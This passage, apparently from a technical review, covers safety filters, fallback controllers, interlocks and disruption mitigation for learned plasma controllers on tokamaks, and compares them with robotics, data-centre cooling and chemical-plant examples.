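The upper limit on the command depends on the height of the plasma:

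| Height | Highest permitted command | Result of proposing +0.2 u_max |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | +0.33 u_max | Passes unchanged |
| 0.5 cm | +0.08 u_max | Weaker upward push |
| 1.0 cm | −0.17 u_max | Reversed |
| 1.5 cm | −0.42 u_max | Reversed |
| 2.0 cm | −0.67 u_max | Plasma held at the edge |
| 2.5 cm | −0.92 u_max | Plasma returns |
| 2.8 cm | −1.07 u_max | No permitted command satisfies the rule |

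The last two rows matter because a disturbance can carry the plasma past the edge. At 2.8 cm the rule requires more than the coils can deliver, so the filter's calculation has no solution, although full power would still bring the plasma back at 0.8 m/s. A filter that stopped here would lose a recoverable plasma. One remedy, which Schoellig and colleagues describe for safety constraints in general, is a slack variable, which lets the calculation break the rule by some amount ε in exchange for a large penalty. The calculation then always produces a command, which in this case would be full power downward.

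Slack cannot make up for a badly placed edge. At the edge, the rule requires bu ≤ −γ times the edge's height. For an edge at 3.5 cm, this is −14 m/s, but the coils can provide only −12 m/s. The filter would not detect the problem in time, because when the plasma is at 3.1 cm, the calculation still has a solution, −11.6 m/s, even though the plasma is already beyond recovery. Engineers therefore have to check that the edge lies within the recoverable region before they use the filter.

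The constant α sets how early the filter intervenes. With α = 2,000 per second, the filter would pass a command of +0.2 u_max unchanged at 1.5 cm and correct it only closer to the edge.

A valid barrier function is much harder to find for a plant with many variables than for this plasma. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, build one from a convex invariant set, which engineers have established ways to compute. For each state, they calculate the factor by which the set must be scaled for its boundary to pass through that state. For a safe range of ±2 cm and a plasma at 1.5 cm, the factor is 0.75, which leaves a margin of 0.25. A single setting controls how early the filter acts.

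### Backup plans and maps of the safe region

A predictive filter needs only a small safe set in advance, where a simple controller can hold the plant indefinitely. At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of T commands that keeps the plant within its limits and brings it into this set. It chooses the sequence whose first command is closest to the policy's, applies that command, and plans again. If the model is exact, the filter can always find a new plan, because it can reuse the rest of the old one and then switch to the simple controller.

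With steps of 0.1 ms and a 2 cm limit, a predictive filter would allow a command of +0.2 u_max when the plasma is at 1.5 cm, because the plasma would rise only to 1.59 cm and full power could still turn it back. The filter would not intervene until the plasma reached about 1.9 cm, whereas the barrier filter in the example starts to reduce the same command at about 0.3 cm. The predictive filter therefore interferes less with the policy but leaves less room for error.

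Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the recoverable region itself. It assigns each state x a value

V(x) = the highest, over all control strategies, of the lowest future margin to the limits.

States with V(x) ≥ 0 are recoverable. A computer finds V by working backwards from the states that violate a limit, usually on a grid. Using V during operation takes little computing, but the grid needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. *Observer-Based Model Predictive Control for Isoflux Regulation in the EXL-50U Spherical Tokamak* (Lu, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) reduces a magnetic model of EXL-50U from 538 variables to 40, which is still far too many for a grid.

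Shields suit plants that engineers can describe with a limited number of distinct states. Suppose that a server room must not exceed 30°C. The temperature rises by 1°C a minute without cooling, and a chiller starts to cool two minutes after a start command. The designer works backwards from 31°C:

1. Remove the state "30°C, chiller off" and the state "30°C, one minute into the start", because both lead to 31°C.
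2. Remove "29°C, chiller off", because it leads to one of those two states whatever the policy does.
3. Keep "28°C, chiller off", but permit only the start command, which brings the temperature to 30°C just as cooling begins.

No further states drop out. If the policy's command would leave the chiller off at 28°C, the shield turns it on. For a real cooling system, engineers would have to choose temperature and time steps small enough that the discrete model does not miss a violation between steps.

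A variant called model predictive shielding avoids the table. It simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed backup controller, and passes the action if the simulation ends safely. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses this kind of check for a simulated car. Its backup controller brakes, and a stationary car is safe in those tasks, so the filter is provably valid there. An elongated plasma has no safe resting state, so such a filter would be only as reliable as its backup controller.

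### What the guarantee depends on

A filter's guarantee is proved only for the model the filter uses. The plasma example shows that a small error in that model can break the guarantee on an unstable plant. In the cases below, the policy always outputs +0.2 u_max, so the filter has to correct it at every step.

Suppose the growth rate is really 500 per second, not 400. The true recoverable distance is then 2.4 cm. A plasma that starts at 1.5 cm should be safe, but the filter's commands are too weak, and the plasma passes 2.4 cm after about 4.5 ms. In the earlier single-circuit model, a 4% error in the plasma's magnetic response is enough to cause this 25% error in growth rate. A more cautious filter would use the highest plausible growth rate. If that were 500 per second, the filter would command −0.54 u_max at 1.5 cm instead of −0.42 u_max.

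An unmodelled push has a similar effect. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound for simple barriers of this kind. If the error in the predicted rate of change is at most δ, the plant can exceed the edge by at most δ/α. For the plasma, an error of 1 m/s allows an excess of 5 mm. An error of 1.5 m/s would allow 7.5 mm, but holding the plasma there would take more than full power, so the bound no longer applies and the plasma is lost.

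The safety filter also needs an accurate measurement of the plasma's position. If the reading is 3 mm too low, the instability and the filter's own rule together triple the error, and the plasma settles at 2.9 cm instead of 2 cm, just short of the point beyond which the controller can't bring it back. Other important quantities, such as the currents that a moving plasma induces in the vessel, have no sensor. Lu and colleagues estimate them with a Kalman filter, which combines a model's predictions with the available measurements. If the estimator and the safety filter use the same inaccurate model, their errors can reinforce each other.

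Delay lets the plasma keep moving before a correction takes effect. Suppose a disturbance suddenly moves the plasma from its target to 1.5 cm, and every command takes effect 1 ms late. The plasma reaches 2.5 cm before the first correction arrives and turns back only at about 2.8 cm. Raising α reduces the excess from an unmodelled push, but the delay limits how far α can be raised. An active filter acts as a feedback controller with a gain of α + γ, so the earlier limit on gain for a 1 ms delay, about 1,330 per second, keeps α below about 930 per second.

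A filter that updates its command only at intervals has a related problem. With α = 1,000 and a command held for 1 ms, a plasma at 1.5 cm would reach 2.1 cm before the next update, even without other delays. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) shrinks the safe set to allow for disturbances, actuator limits and the time between updates. The same approach would work for a plasma, but it would leave the policy a smaller region in which to act freely.

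Computing time depends on the type of filter. A barrier filter usually solves a small quadratic program, which minimizes a quadratic function under linear constraints. A predictive filter has to plan many steps ahead. Lu and colleagues' simulated controller, which solves a similar planning problem, took 0.41 to 0.44 ms on average, within a control period of 1 ms. They report that 99% of its calculations finished within 1 ms. Up to 1% may therefore finish late, or as many as ten commands per second, so a filter of this kind needs a default command for missed deadlines, such as continuing with the previous backup plan.

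Limits can also conflict when they depend on the same actuator. Returning a plasma to its target may require more current from a coil that is already at its limit. No command can then satisfy both requirements, so the designer has to decide in advance which limit the filter may break. The filter also enforces only the limits included in its calculation. In the ARC simulations of *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate*, a quadratic program sets coil voltages to hold the growth rate near 5 per second, slow enough for the coils to control the instability. The program does not stop the plasma's shape from drifting over several seconds, so the study calls for a separate shape controller.

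### A filter on real robots

The clearest recent hardware test of a barrier filter comes from robotics. In July 2026, Muraccioli and colleagues reported results for a robotic arm and for the Unitree H1, a walking humanoid robot with 19 joints. Their filter limits joint positions, speeds, torques and the distance between body parts.

A motor torque changes a joint's acceleration, not its position directly, so the filter has to brake the joint before it reaches its limit. It requires

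acceleration ≤ −λv + (λ²/4ζ²)·d,

where v is the joint's speed towards the limit, d is the remaining distance, and λ and ζ are settings. With λ = 20 per second and ζ = 1, a joint that is 0.1 radians from its limit and approaching at 1 radian per second must decelerate by at least 10 radians per second squared. A tokamak needs a similar rule, because a coil voltage first has to change the current before the plasma's motion changes.

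On the humanoid, the policy alone broke limits 10.04 times per second, and the filter reduced this to 0.80. The policy had already been trained with the graded termination method of Chane-Sane and colleagues, so training alone had not been enough to keep it within limits. Nearly all of the 92% reduction was in torque violations, which makes it less impressive than it sounds.

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter that stays near the policy's torque | Filter that stays near the resulting acceleration |
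|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 8.97 per second | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 per second | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 per second | 0 | 0 |

A simple cap on the policy's output can also prevent excessive torque. Joint speed is a better test of the filter because it depends on the robot's dynamics. One version of the filter cut joint-speed violations by about a quarter, and the other increased them by about a quarter. In simulation, both versions eliminated every violation.

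The difference probably comes from errors in the model of the robot. The manufacturer's model was off by more than 8 kg, over 10% of the robot's weight, and Muraccioli and colleagues could only partly correct it. They estimated the remaining forces from the robot's motion, but the estimate lagged when a foot hit the ground. The version that stays near the policy's acceleration is more sensitive to such errors because it also uses the model to calculate that acceleration.

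The filter took about 0.35 ms of each 2.5 ms control period, so computing time was not a problem. On the arm, it eliminated all violations and left normal movements almost unchanged. When Muraccioli and colleagues started the arm from an unfamiliar position, the policy alone exceeded a joint limit and triggered an emergency shutdown, while the filtered policy stayed within the limit.

In another test, the filter failed to prevent falls because it had no rule requiring the robot to stay upright. In 200 simulated runs at high walking speed, it prevented all joint violations and collisions, and the median run lasted 3.1 seconds, compared with 2.6 without it, but every filtered run ended in a fall. On uneven ground, the filter's calculation had no solution in roughly 5–11% of cases, depending on the version. The program then either damped the joints or returned control to the policy with a cap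 on torque, and neither option guaranteed safety.

### Learned filters

When the model is poor or the calculation is too slow, designers can train the filter itself. In May 2026, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a network built like a quadratic program. It minimises the change to the proposed command y₀, subject to

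Hy + Wx + c ≥ 0,

where y is the planned sequence of commands and x is the state of the plant. An ordinary predictive filter derives H, W and c from a model. Yin and colleagues learned them by reinforcement learning, with penalties for violations and for unnecessary changes to the command.

They tested the filter in simulation on a pole balanced on a moving cart. The original controller's commands contained random errors, and the table gives the share of time steps in which the system broke a limit.

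| Filter | Balancing, average error 5 | Balancing, average error 8 | Tracking, average error 5 | Tracking, average error 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 85.3% | 23.3% | 97.3% |
| Predictive filter with a model | 0% | No solution | 68.1% | No solution |
| Ordinary neural network | 7.4% | 9.6% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Learned quadratic program | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The learned filter also needed about 36 times fewer arithmetic operations per step than the predictive one. Yin and colleagues attribute the predictive filter's failures to its short planning horizon. But a predictive filter with an exact model and a proper terminal set should keep finding solutions once it has found one. Their version used a linear model of the nonlinear cart, and it also failed on a simpler linear system. A better-designed predictive filter might have performed much better, so the comparison is weak evidence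 about predictive filters in general.

Engineers can check this filter after training, unlike an ordinary neural network. They use a second optimisation program to find the worst case, which is the safe starting state and proposed command that bring the next state furthest outside the safe set. If the next state stays inside the set even then, the filter is safe for every command the policy might propose. The exact problem is hard to solve, so Yin and colleagues suggest calculating a bound on the worst case. If the bound is favourable, the filter is proven safe. Otherwise, the check is inconclusive.

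The certificate applies only to a linear plant without disturbances, so it does not cover the nonlinear cart in the table. Computing it requires the plant's equations, although training the filter does not. It also assumes that the filter solves its quadratic program fully, whereas a fast version stops after a fixed number of iterations, such as ten. The published tests measured violation rates and did not include a completed certificate.

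Wabersich and colleagues similarly offer a learned approximation of their barrier filter for machines with very little computing time, but their formal guarantee covers only the exact calculation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* also finds that a filter based on a learned value function greatly reduces violations but does not guarantee safety.

### Training the policy with its filter

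If designers add a filter only after training, the policy was not trained with its corrections. It may keep issuing the same unsafe command while the filter keeps replacing it, and the plant can get stuck near the edge of the safe set. Designers can instead run the filter in the simulator during training. The policy then learns how the filtered plant behaves, and the reward needs no separate penalty for breaking a limit.

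In principle, a safety filter does not reduce performance, because a perfect filter changes only unsafe commands and leaves the best safe policy available. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves a result of this kind for a single controller. In September 2026, Wu, Yang and colleagues extended it to two competing robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* and tested the idea in practice.

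Wu and colleagues tested a safety filter in a game between two four-legged robots, in which one tried to reach a line and the other tried to stop it. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. They first trained the filter against a simulated opponent that tried to force such failures. The training produced a critic that estimated whether a command was safe and a fallback policy for when the filter found no safe command. They then trained the playing policy with the filter in place. For comparison, they trained policies by four standard methods and tested each with and without the same filter.

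| Training method | Games without a safety violation: no filter | Filter added afterwards | Games won: no filter | Filter added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended episodes | 69.7% | 69.1% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty | 68.9% | 76.6% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 46.9% | 71.4% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Lagrangian | 67.6% | 75.7% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

The policy trained with the filter avoided violations in 87.9% of games and won 77.5%. Adding the filter only after training usually improved safety but lowered the win rate for three of the four methods. In a second game, in which both robots tried to score, adding it after training improved safety for every method, by up to 22 percentage points, with little effect on wins. But the policy trained with the filter won 76.5% of those games, and no other policy won more than 56%.

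This policy succeeded in 7 of 10 rounds in each role against a human opponent on a real field. It avoided violations in 8 rounds as attacker and 9 as defender. The other policies ran without filters in those rounds, so the hardware results don't show how much training with a filter helped beyond running with one.

A violation rate of about one game in ten is far too high for a tokamak, and it shows how far the learned filter is from the perfect one in the proof. When a policy is trained with a filter that corrects every dangerous proposal without reducing the reward, training does not discourage the policy from making such proposals. If the filter then fails, the policy may be more dangerous than one trained without a filter. Designers could add a small penalty for each correction. Muraccioli and colleagues raise a different concern, that a filter introduced too early in training could restrict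 exploration.

The extra computing would hardly matter for plasma control, because the filters described here take less than a millisecond per step, far less than the TCV simulator takes.

### The nearest tests on tokamaks

No published tokamak experiment appears to have used a barrier, predictive or reachability filter with a reinforcement-learning policy. The closest hardware tests, all on TCV, used related methods with conventional controllers or a different kind of neural network.

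Frattolillo, Mele and colleagues tested a quadratic program that keeps coil currents within their limits (*Implementation of an ITER-relevant QP-based Current Limit Avoidance algorithm*, 2025). The program adjusts the targets that a conventional shape controller sends to a faster inner controller. It uses the measured currents and the requested changes to predict where each current will settle. If a current would settle beyond its limit, the program shifts the load to other coils in the way that least disturbs the plasma's shape.

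In three discharges, researchers set artificially low limits for some coils, and the program brought the currents down while the plasma kept roughly its intended shape. When they lowered the limits on three coils to 2,500 amperes, one current remained about 50 amperes too high because the inner controller did not exactly follow the safe value the program had requested. A filter that adjusts targets therefore needs a margin for the errors of the controller beneath it. The method also accounts only for the values at which currents will settle, so currents could still briefly exceed their limits before they settle.

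Model predictive control can limit the whole path because it plans the currents at every step. Mele, Topalova and colleagues (2025), in *First experimental demonstration of plasma shape control in a tokamak*, ran such a controller on TCV, planning about 30 ms ahead. At each step it chose 48 values subject to 480 constraints. The longest calculation in their benchmark took 0.48 ms, well within the 2 ms control period. The plasma reached its target shape in less than 0.1 seconds, but small oscillations remained, possibly because the shape controller interacted with the vertical one. A coil reached its current limit only in a simulated test.

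*An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes a TCV experiment in which a neural network calculates suitable coil currents for a desired plasma shape and passes them as targets to a conventional controller. This separation lets engineers build machine protection into the conventional controller. It also gives the network less direct control than the reinforcement-learning policy on TCV, which sets the coil voltages itself.

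A filter for that policy would have to work within its 0.1 ms control cycle. TCV already estimates the plasma's vertical position fast enough for its conventional stabiliser, which runs at the same rate, so a simple barrier on height looks feasible. A barrier on the gap would be harder because it requires the full shape of the plasma, and the reconstruction that provides this limits TCV's shape controller to 1,000 updates per second. In the millisecond between updates, a displacement of the tallest plasma in the TCV experiments would grow fourfold.

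## Interlocks, fallback controllers and operators

A safety filter can fail, just like the policy it corrects, so a plant where the resulting accident would be unacceptable needs protection that still works when both have failed. "Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning", which describes the TCV controller, states that its policies were trained to avoid conditions that lead to disruptions but are not guaranteed to do so. It recommends that any tokamak that cannot tolerate certain disruptions keep a simpler fallback controller or an interlock in place during experiments.

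A fallback controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the learned one fails. An interlock is a simple, independent device or program that stops or limits the plant when a measurement crosses a threshold.

### Taking control and giving it back

In the tests on TCV, DIII-D, EXL-50U and EAST, a conventional controller always ran the first part of the discharge. On TCV it formed the plasma and held its position and current until the learned policy took over at a fixed time, 87 ms into the discharge. The training simulations started from a reconstruction of the plasma at that moment in an earlier discharge, so the policy took over in a state similar to those in its training. The policy had only half of each 0.1 ms cycle for its calculation, because signal processing and logging used the rest. Before each deployment, the team ran the compiled policy through an automated benchmark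 to confirm it met this deadline.

Xing and colleagues let the policy act only within a set time window on EXL-50U, then returned control to the machine's usual system. A short window limits how long a bad policy can run, but it offers little protection against a fast instability. In the earlier example plasma, a displacement doubles every 1.7 ms, so a 200 ms window contains more than 100 doubling times.

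A timed return to the conventional controller can also come at a bad moment. In shot 20177, the plasma was already drifting and oscillating when the policy's window ended, and it made large vertical movements afterwards. Xing and colleagues do not count those movements against the policy because they happened outside its window. The HL-3 disruptions described earlier also followed a return to the PID system. In both cases, control was returned on schedule, regardless of whether the conventional controller could handle the plasma. An evaluation of a learned controller should therefore include the period just after it hands back control.

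Subbotin and colleagues tested their policy at the end of DIII-D discharges to avoid interfering with other experiments. A disruption at that point wastes less research time but puts just as much force on the machine.

DIII-D also had a safeguard that needs no handover. Its conventional vertical stabiliser estimates the plasma's height from a few magnetic probes and updates its command 20,000 times a second, five times as often as the policy. The control system adds the stabiliser's commands to those of the shape controller, so the stabiliser could stay on while the policy ran. But a test with the stabiliser on reveals less about the policy, so the three-second test in shot 201382, in which the stabiliser switched off partway through, was more informative than the first test.

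### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture is a standard design for switching between controllers according to the state of the plant instead of the clock. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that chooses between them. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity".

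Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle.

The decision module only has to determine whether the trusted controller could still recover the plant after a command, not whether the command is a good one. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the trusted controller keeps the plant within its limits from then on. There can be fewer of these states than there would be under the best possible controller, because the trusted controller may not use the best available commands.

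Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, illustrate this with a rover whose trusted controller simply brakes. At speed v and with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of

v²/(2a)

to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, that is 2 metres. If the decision module waits until an obstacle is 1.5 metres away, the rover hits it, even though the braking controller works perfectly.

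The same calculation leaves less margin for an unstable plasma. In the illustrative case, the growth rate is 400 per second and the coils at full power can bring the plasma back from a height of at most just under 3 cm. Suppose the policy fails in the worst way, pushing the plasma upward at full power until the fallback controller's commands take effect. The table shows the greatest height at which the decision module can still leave the policy in control until its next check.

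| Time between checks | Delay before commands take effect | Fallback uses full power | Fallback uses half power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | None | 3.0 cm | 1.5 cm |
| 0.1 ms | None | 2.8 cm | 1.3 cm |
| 1 ms | None | 1.0 cm | 0.02 cm |
| 0.1 ms | 1 ms | 0.9 cm | No safe height |
| 1 ms | 1 ms | No safe height | No safe height |

In the last row, the policy could lose a plasma that was exactly on target before the fallback controller had any effect. A good fallback controller is therefore no use on a fast plant unless the monitoring and power supplies are fast too. Limiting how much of the coils' power the policy can use would help, since the table assumes it can use all of it.

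To simplify the calculation, designers often shrink the recoverable region by the farthest the plant could move between checks at its greatest possible speed. For 1 ms checks, no delay and a full-power fallback, this gives a threshold of 0.6 cm instead of 1.0 cm. The simpler rule is safe, but it takes control from the policy earlier than necessary.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to reduce this kind of caution. It calculates recoverable regions in advance for many operating conditions, then combines the relevant ones while the plant runs. The decision module can also choose among several trusted controllers. In tests on a wheeled robot, the robot remained safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. The decision module took 0.028 ms on average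 and 4.13 ms at worst. The worst case was less than a tenth of the robot's control period, but it would last 41 control cycles on TCV.

### Filters, blends and switches

Jäger and colleagues prefer switching to the command-by-command correction of a safety filter, partly because a filter can turn on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe region and wear out the actuators. Another alternative is to blend the two controllers:

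u = (1 − σ)·u_policy + σ·u_trusted,

where σ rises from 0 to 1 as the plant approaches a limit. This avoids abrupt changes, but the two commands can cancel out. If the policy pushes a plasma upward at full power and the trusted controller pushes it downward at full power, σ = 0.5 produces a command of zero. On an elongated plasma, the displacement then keeps growing.

A Simplex system can also switch back and forth too often. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that alternating between two controllers can make a plant unstable. In the traditional design, the trusted controller never hands control back. Phan and colleagues return control to the policy only when the plant is well inside the safe region, or when a simulation shows that the policy would not trigger another switch soon. For a tokamak discharge that lasts a few seconds,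 it seems simpler to leave the trusted controller in charge until the end.

A trusted controller can also affect what a policy learns. Phan and colleagues used two methods to train policies to balance a simulated pendulum. In one, the trusted controller replaced each unrecoverable command, and the learning algorithm trained on the replacement. In the other, the algorithm trained on the unrecoverable command, with a large penalty, and the trusted controller then ended the run safely. In tests from 1,000 starting states, policies trained on the replacements issued an unrecoverable command in every run, while policies trained with the penalty never did.

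The system is simple, but the result supports the earlier concern that a policy trained with a perfect filter may come to depend on the filter.

### Keeping the protection separate

A decision module helps only if it survives whatever disabled the policy. Sha lists three properties that engineers need to verify:

- Faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching software.
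- The simple controller always runs on time.
- It works correctly despite all the faults that the design is supposed to tolerate.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects the plant only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system fault crashes the trusted controller or the decision module, the plant has no protection.

Nesti and colleagues use a hypervisor, a small program, to divide one computer chip into two isolated parts. One part runs the neural network under Linux. The other contains the trusted controller, the safety monitor, and the software that reads the sensors and drives the actuators. The system can switch to the trusted controller if the network's command is dangerous or arrives late. They demonstrated the design on a balancing pendulum and a rover. Because both parts share a chip, some hardware faults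 could disable them together.

A tokamak's conventional control system runs the plasma before the policy takes over, so it is a natural candidate for the trusted controller. To build a Simplex system, engineers would also need to calculate which plasma states that controller can recover from, and check many times per millisecond that the plasma is still in one of them.

A fallback controller uses the same coils and power supplies as the policy, and usually many of the same sensors. It cannot help if one of these has failed, so the plant needs some protection that does not depend on being able to control it.

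### Interlocks on a tokamak

*The upgrade of EAST Safety and Interlock system* (2020) describes a local interlock for each major subsystem's equipment and a central interlock that connects them through a dedicated network and hard-wired circuits, so that a fault in one subsystem can trigger action in another. For the fastest functions, custom hardware compares signals such as plasma current and density with preset thresholds. When a signal exceeds its threshold, the hardware can trigger a safe stop of the plasma or discharge the current from the shaping coils.

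These comparisons need no model of the plasma and do not use the policy's calculations. That mattered in shot 152246, where the machine's protection system caught an excessive coil current that the policy could not detect.

A threshold works well for coil current, which is easy to measure and usually rises slowly enough to leave time to respond. Plasma height is harder to protect with a threshold because an alarm triggered when the plasma reaches the wall comes too late, and cutting power to the coils does not make an unstable plasma safe. Large tokamaks therefore need a way to reduce the damage when a disruption is imminent or has begun.

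### Disruption mitigation on ITER

According to ITER's *Disruption mitigation*, a disruption could severely melt components inside the vessel and shorten the machine's life. The *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop* (2023) calls disruptions the largest threat to ITER's research programme, but says mitigation should be a last resort.

ITER's disruption mitigation method is shattered pellet injection. *ITER Disruption Mitigation System Design and Application Strategy* (Jachmich, Lehnen and colleagues, 2025) describes 27 injectors, each of which freezes hydrogen, or a mixture of hydrogen and neon, into a pellet up to 28.5 mm wide and 57 mm long. A burst of gas fires the pellet at up to about 500 metres per second against an angled surface, where it breaks into fragments that fly into the plasma.

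The neon radiates the plasma's energy as light, which spreads the heat over more of the wall. The amount of neon also controls how fast the plasma current decays, and therefore the forces on the machine. The hydrogen makes the plasma denser to prevent runaway electrons, which the electric field accelerates faster than collisions can slow them. A beam of these electrons can damage the wall where it hits.

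A separate Advanced Protection System triggers the injection, and the material reaches the plasma within about 17 ms. At the ITER growth rates given earlier, 5 to 20 per second, a vertical displacement grows by only 9–40% in that time. At the illustrative plasma's growth rate of 400 per second, it would grow almost 900-fold. A system with ITER's response time would therefore be far too slow for vertical displacement events on some smaller machines.

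Whether a disruption needs mitigation depends on the plasma current. Jachmich and colleagues expect that ITER may need to control the forces from disruptions above 8.4 million amperes. Above 11 million amperes, it must also protect the wall from the heat that the plasma's magnetic energy produces. ITER's first campaign will raise the current in stages to 15 million amperes, and operators will deliberately cause disruptions along the way to measure the loads and revise the disruption budget. The low-current part of that campaign would be the safest time to try a learned controller.

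### When a trip stresses the machine

Mitigation is a controlled disruption, so it also puts heat and force on the machine. To control the forces on ITER, the plasma must absorb between 5 × 10²¹ and 3.5 × 10²² neon atoms, only a sevenfold range. With too little neon, the current flows for too long, and with too much, it decays too fast, which also raises the risk of runaway electrons.

US ITER (2026), the American contribution to the project, lists 8–10 kPa·m³ of gas for protecting the wall from heat and up to 90 kPa·m³ for preventing runaway electrons. The material must also arrive before a large population of runaway electrons can develop, according to *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models* (2026).

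Jachmich and colleagues describe a conflict between preventing runaway electrons and limiting the damage if prevention fails. In one possible plan for a 15-million-ampere discharge, the plasma absorbs only about 15% of the injected hydrogen before it enters H-mode, so the plan uses eight pellets containing about 15 × 10²⁴ hydrogen atoms in total. If a runaway beam forms anyway, the unabsorbed hydrogen can increase the damage done when the beam terminates. The plan injects roughly 9 to 17 times the predicted safe limit for that case, which is 0.9–1.7 × 10²⁴ atoms.

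A protection system that triggers too easily could itself cause harm. ITER's engineers plan to use the first campaign to find out which injection schemes work, then choose the final pellet sizes.

### Disruption alarms on EXL-50U

*A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller system on the machine that Xing and colleagues used. A neural network reads eight signals every millisecond, including plasma current, density, radiation and position. If its estimate of disruption risk exceeds a threshold, the control system can trigger massive gas injection, the method that JET used.

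Of the 160 discharges in an online test, 51 disrupted. The network gave at least 15 ms of warning for 42 of these and missed the other nine. It raised false alarms in 18 of the 109 normal discharges, or 16.5%. The false-alarm rate was 7.2% in an earlier test that mixed discharges from different periods in the training and test data. Zhou and colleagues explain that such mixing makes the test data more similar to the training data. The online result is therefore a better guide to how the system will perform as the machine changes.

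The alarm takes less than 1 ms, and the gas valve opens fully within 0.5 ms. In a trial injection, the plasma lost its heat about 5 ms after the trigger, and its current began to fall after about 13 ms. The 15 ms warning is meant to leave enough time for this.

If an uncorrected vertical instability grows exponentially at 400 per second until the plasma reaches a wall 5 cm away, the displacement 15 ms before contact is only about 0.12 mm. An alarm based on position could not recognise such a small movement as the start of an accident. To give 15 ms of warning, an alarm would have to detect the conditions that lead to loss of control, and the network does not yet receive several measurements that might help, such as signals of locked magnetic disturbances.

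This alarm is also learned. It could help protect against a failing controller, but it has the same weakness outside its training data, and both use the same measurement of vertical position. A fixed threshold on a separate sensor would be less capable but more independent.

### Cooling systems

Slower plants are much easier to protect, and Google's data centres are the best-known example. In 2016, DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The system made recommendations, and human operators decided whether to carry them out. In 2018, DeepMind and Google announced that a newer version controlled the cooling directly and saved about 30% on average.

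The 2018 system chose new settings every five minutes, an interval that would contain 3 million control cycles on TCV. Each decision passed through several checks:

1. The program estimated how confident it was in each possible action and discarded those with too much uncertainty.
2. It compared the remaining actions with safety limits that the data centre's operators had set.
3. It sent its choice from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against a separate list of limits.
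4. If the plant broke a safety constraint, the local system returned to a neutral state and conventional rules took over.

Operators could also switch off AI control at any time. Google kept the system within a narrower range of conditions than the equipment allowed, giving up some energy savings for reliability.

The second check protects against errors in the cloud program and in the connection to it. It protects less well against a faulty temperature sensor, because both checks may rely on the same reading. This arrangement would not be enough for an unstable plasma, mainly because a person would not have time to notice a problem and respond, as they do in a data centre.

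DeepMind and Google later worked with the building-equipment company Trane on commercial cooling systems, and in 2022 they reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live tests at two sites. These savings are smaller than the data-centre figures, but the buildings and existing controllers were different, so the comparison is loose. Energy savings also do not directly measure safety, because a controller can save energy by running closer to a temperature limit. Operators therefore need a record of how often and how far the plant exceeded its limits under each controller.

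### A distillation column

In the longest-running published example from a chemical plant, a reinforcement-learning controller from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa ran a distillation column for 35 days in January and February 2022. The plant now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, was difficult to automate with conventional methods, so experienced operators had been adjusting its valves by hand. The controller had to maintain product quality and liquid levels while using as much waste heat as possible.

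After the trial, the plant kept using the controller for most of a year. In March 2023, Yokogawa announced that ENEOS Materials had adopted the controller for routine operation, and that it had cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by about 40% compared with manual control.

This is much longer than any test of a learned controller on a tokamak. The 35 days alone amount to 840 hours, whereas the six HL-3 runs described earlier total about one second. But running time alone is not a direct measure of safety. A column responds over minutes, operators can return to manual control, and removing the heat brings it towards a safe state. A policy failure that would end a tokamak discharge in milliseconds might cause only a batch of poor product in a column.

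### What safety standards require

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Both standards deal mainly with harm to people and the environment, but similar methods apply to protecting a machine from expensive damage, which EAST's engineers call investment protection.

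Engineers estimate how often a hazard would occur without a safety function and decide how often they can accept it. The difference determines the safety integrity level (SIL) that the function must meet.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
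| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
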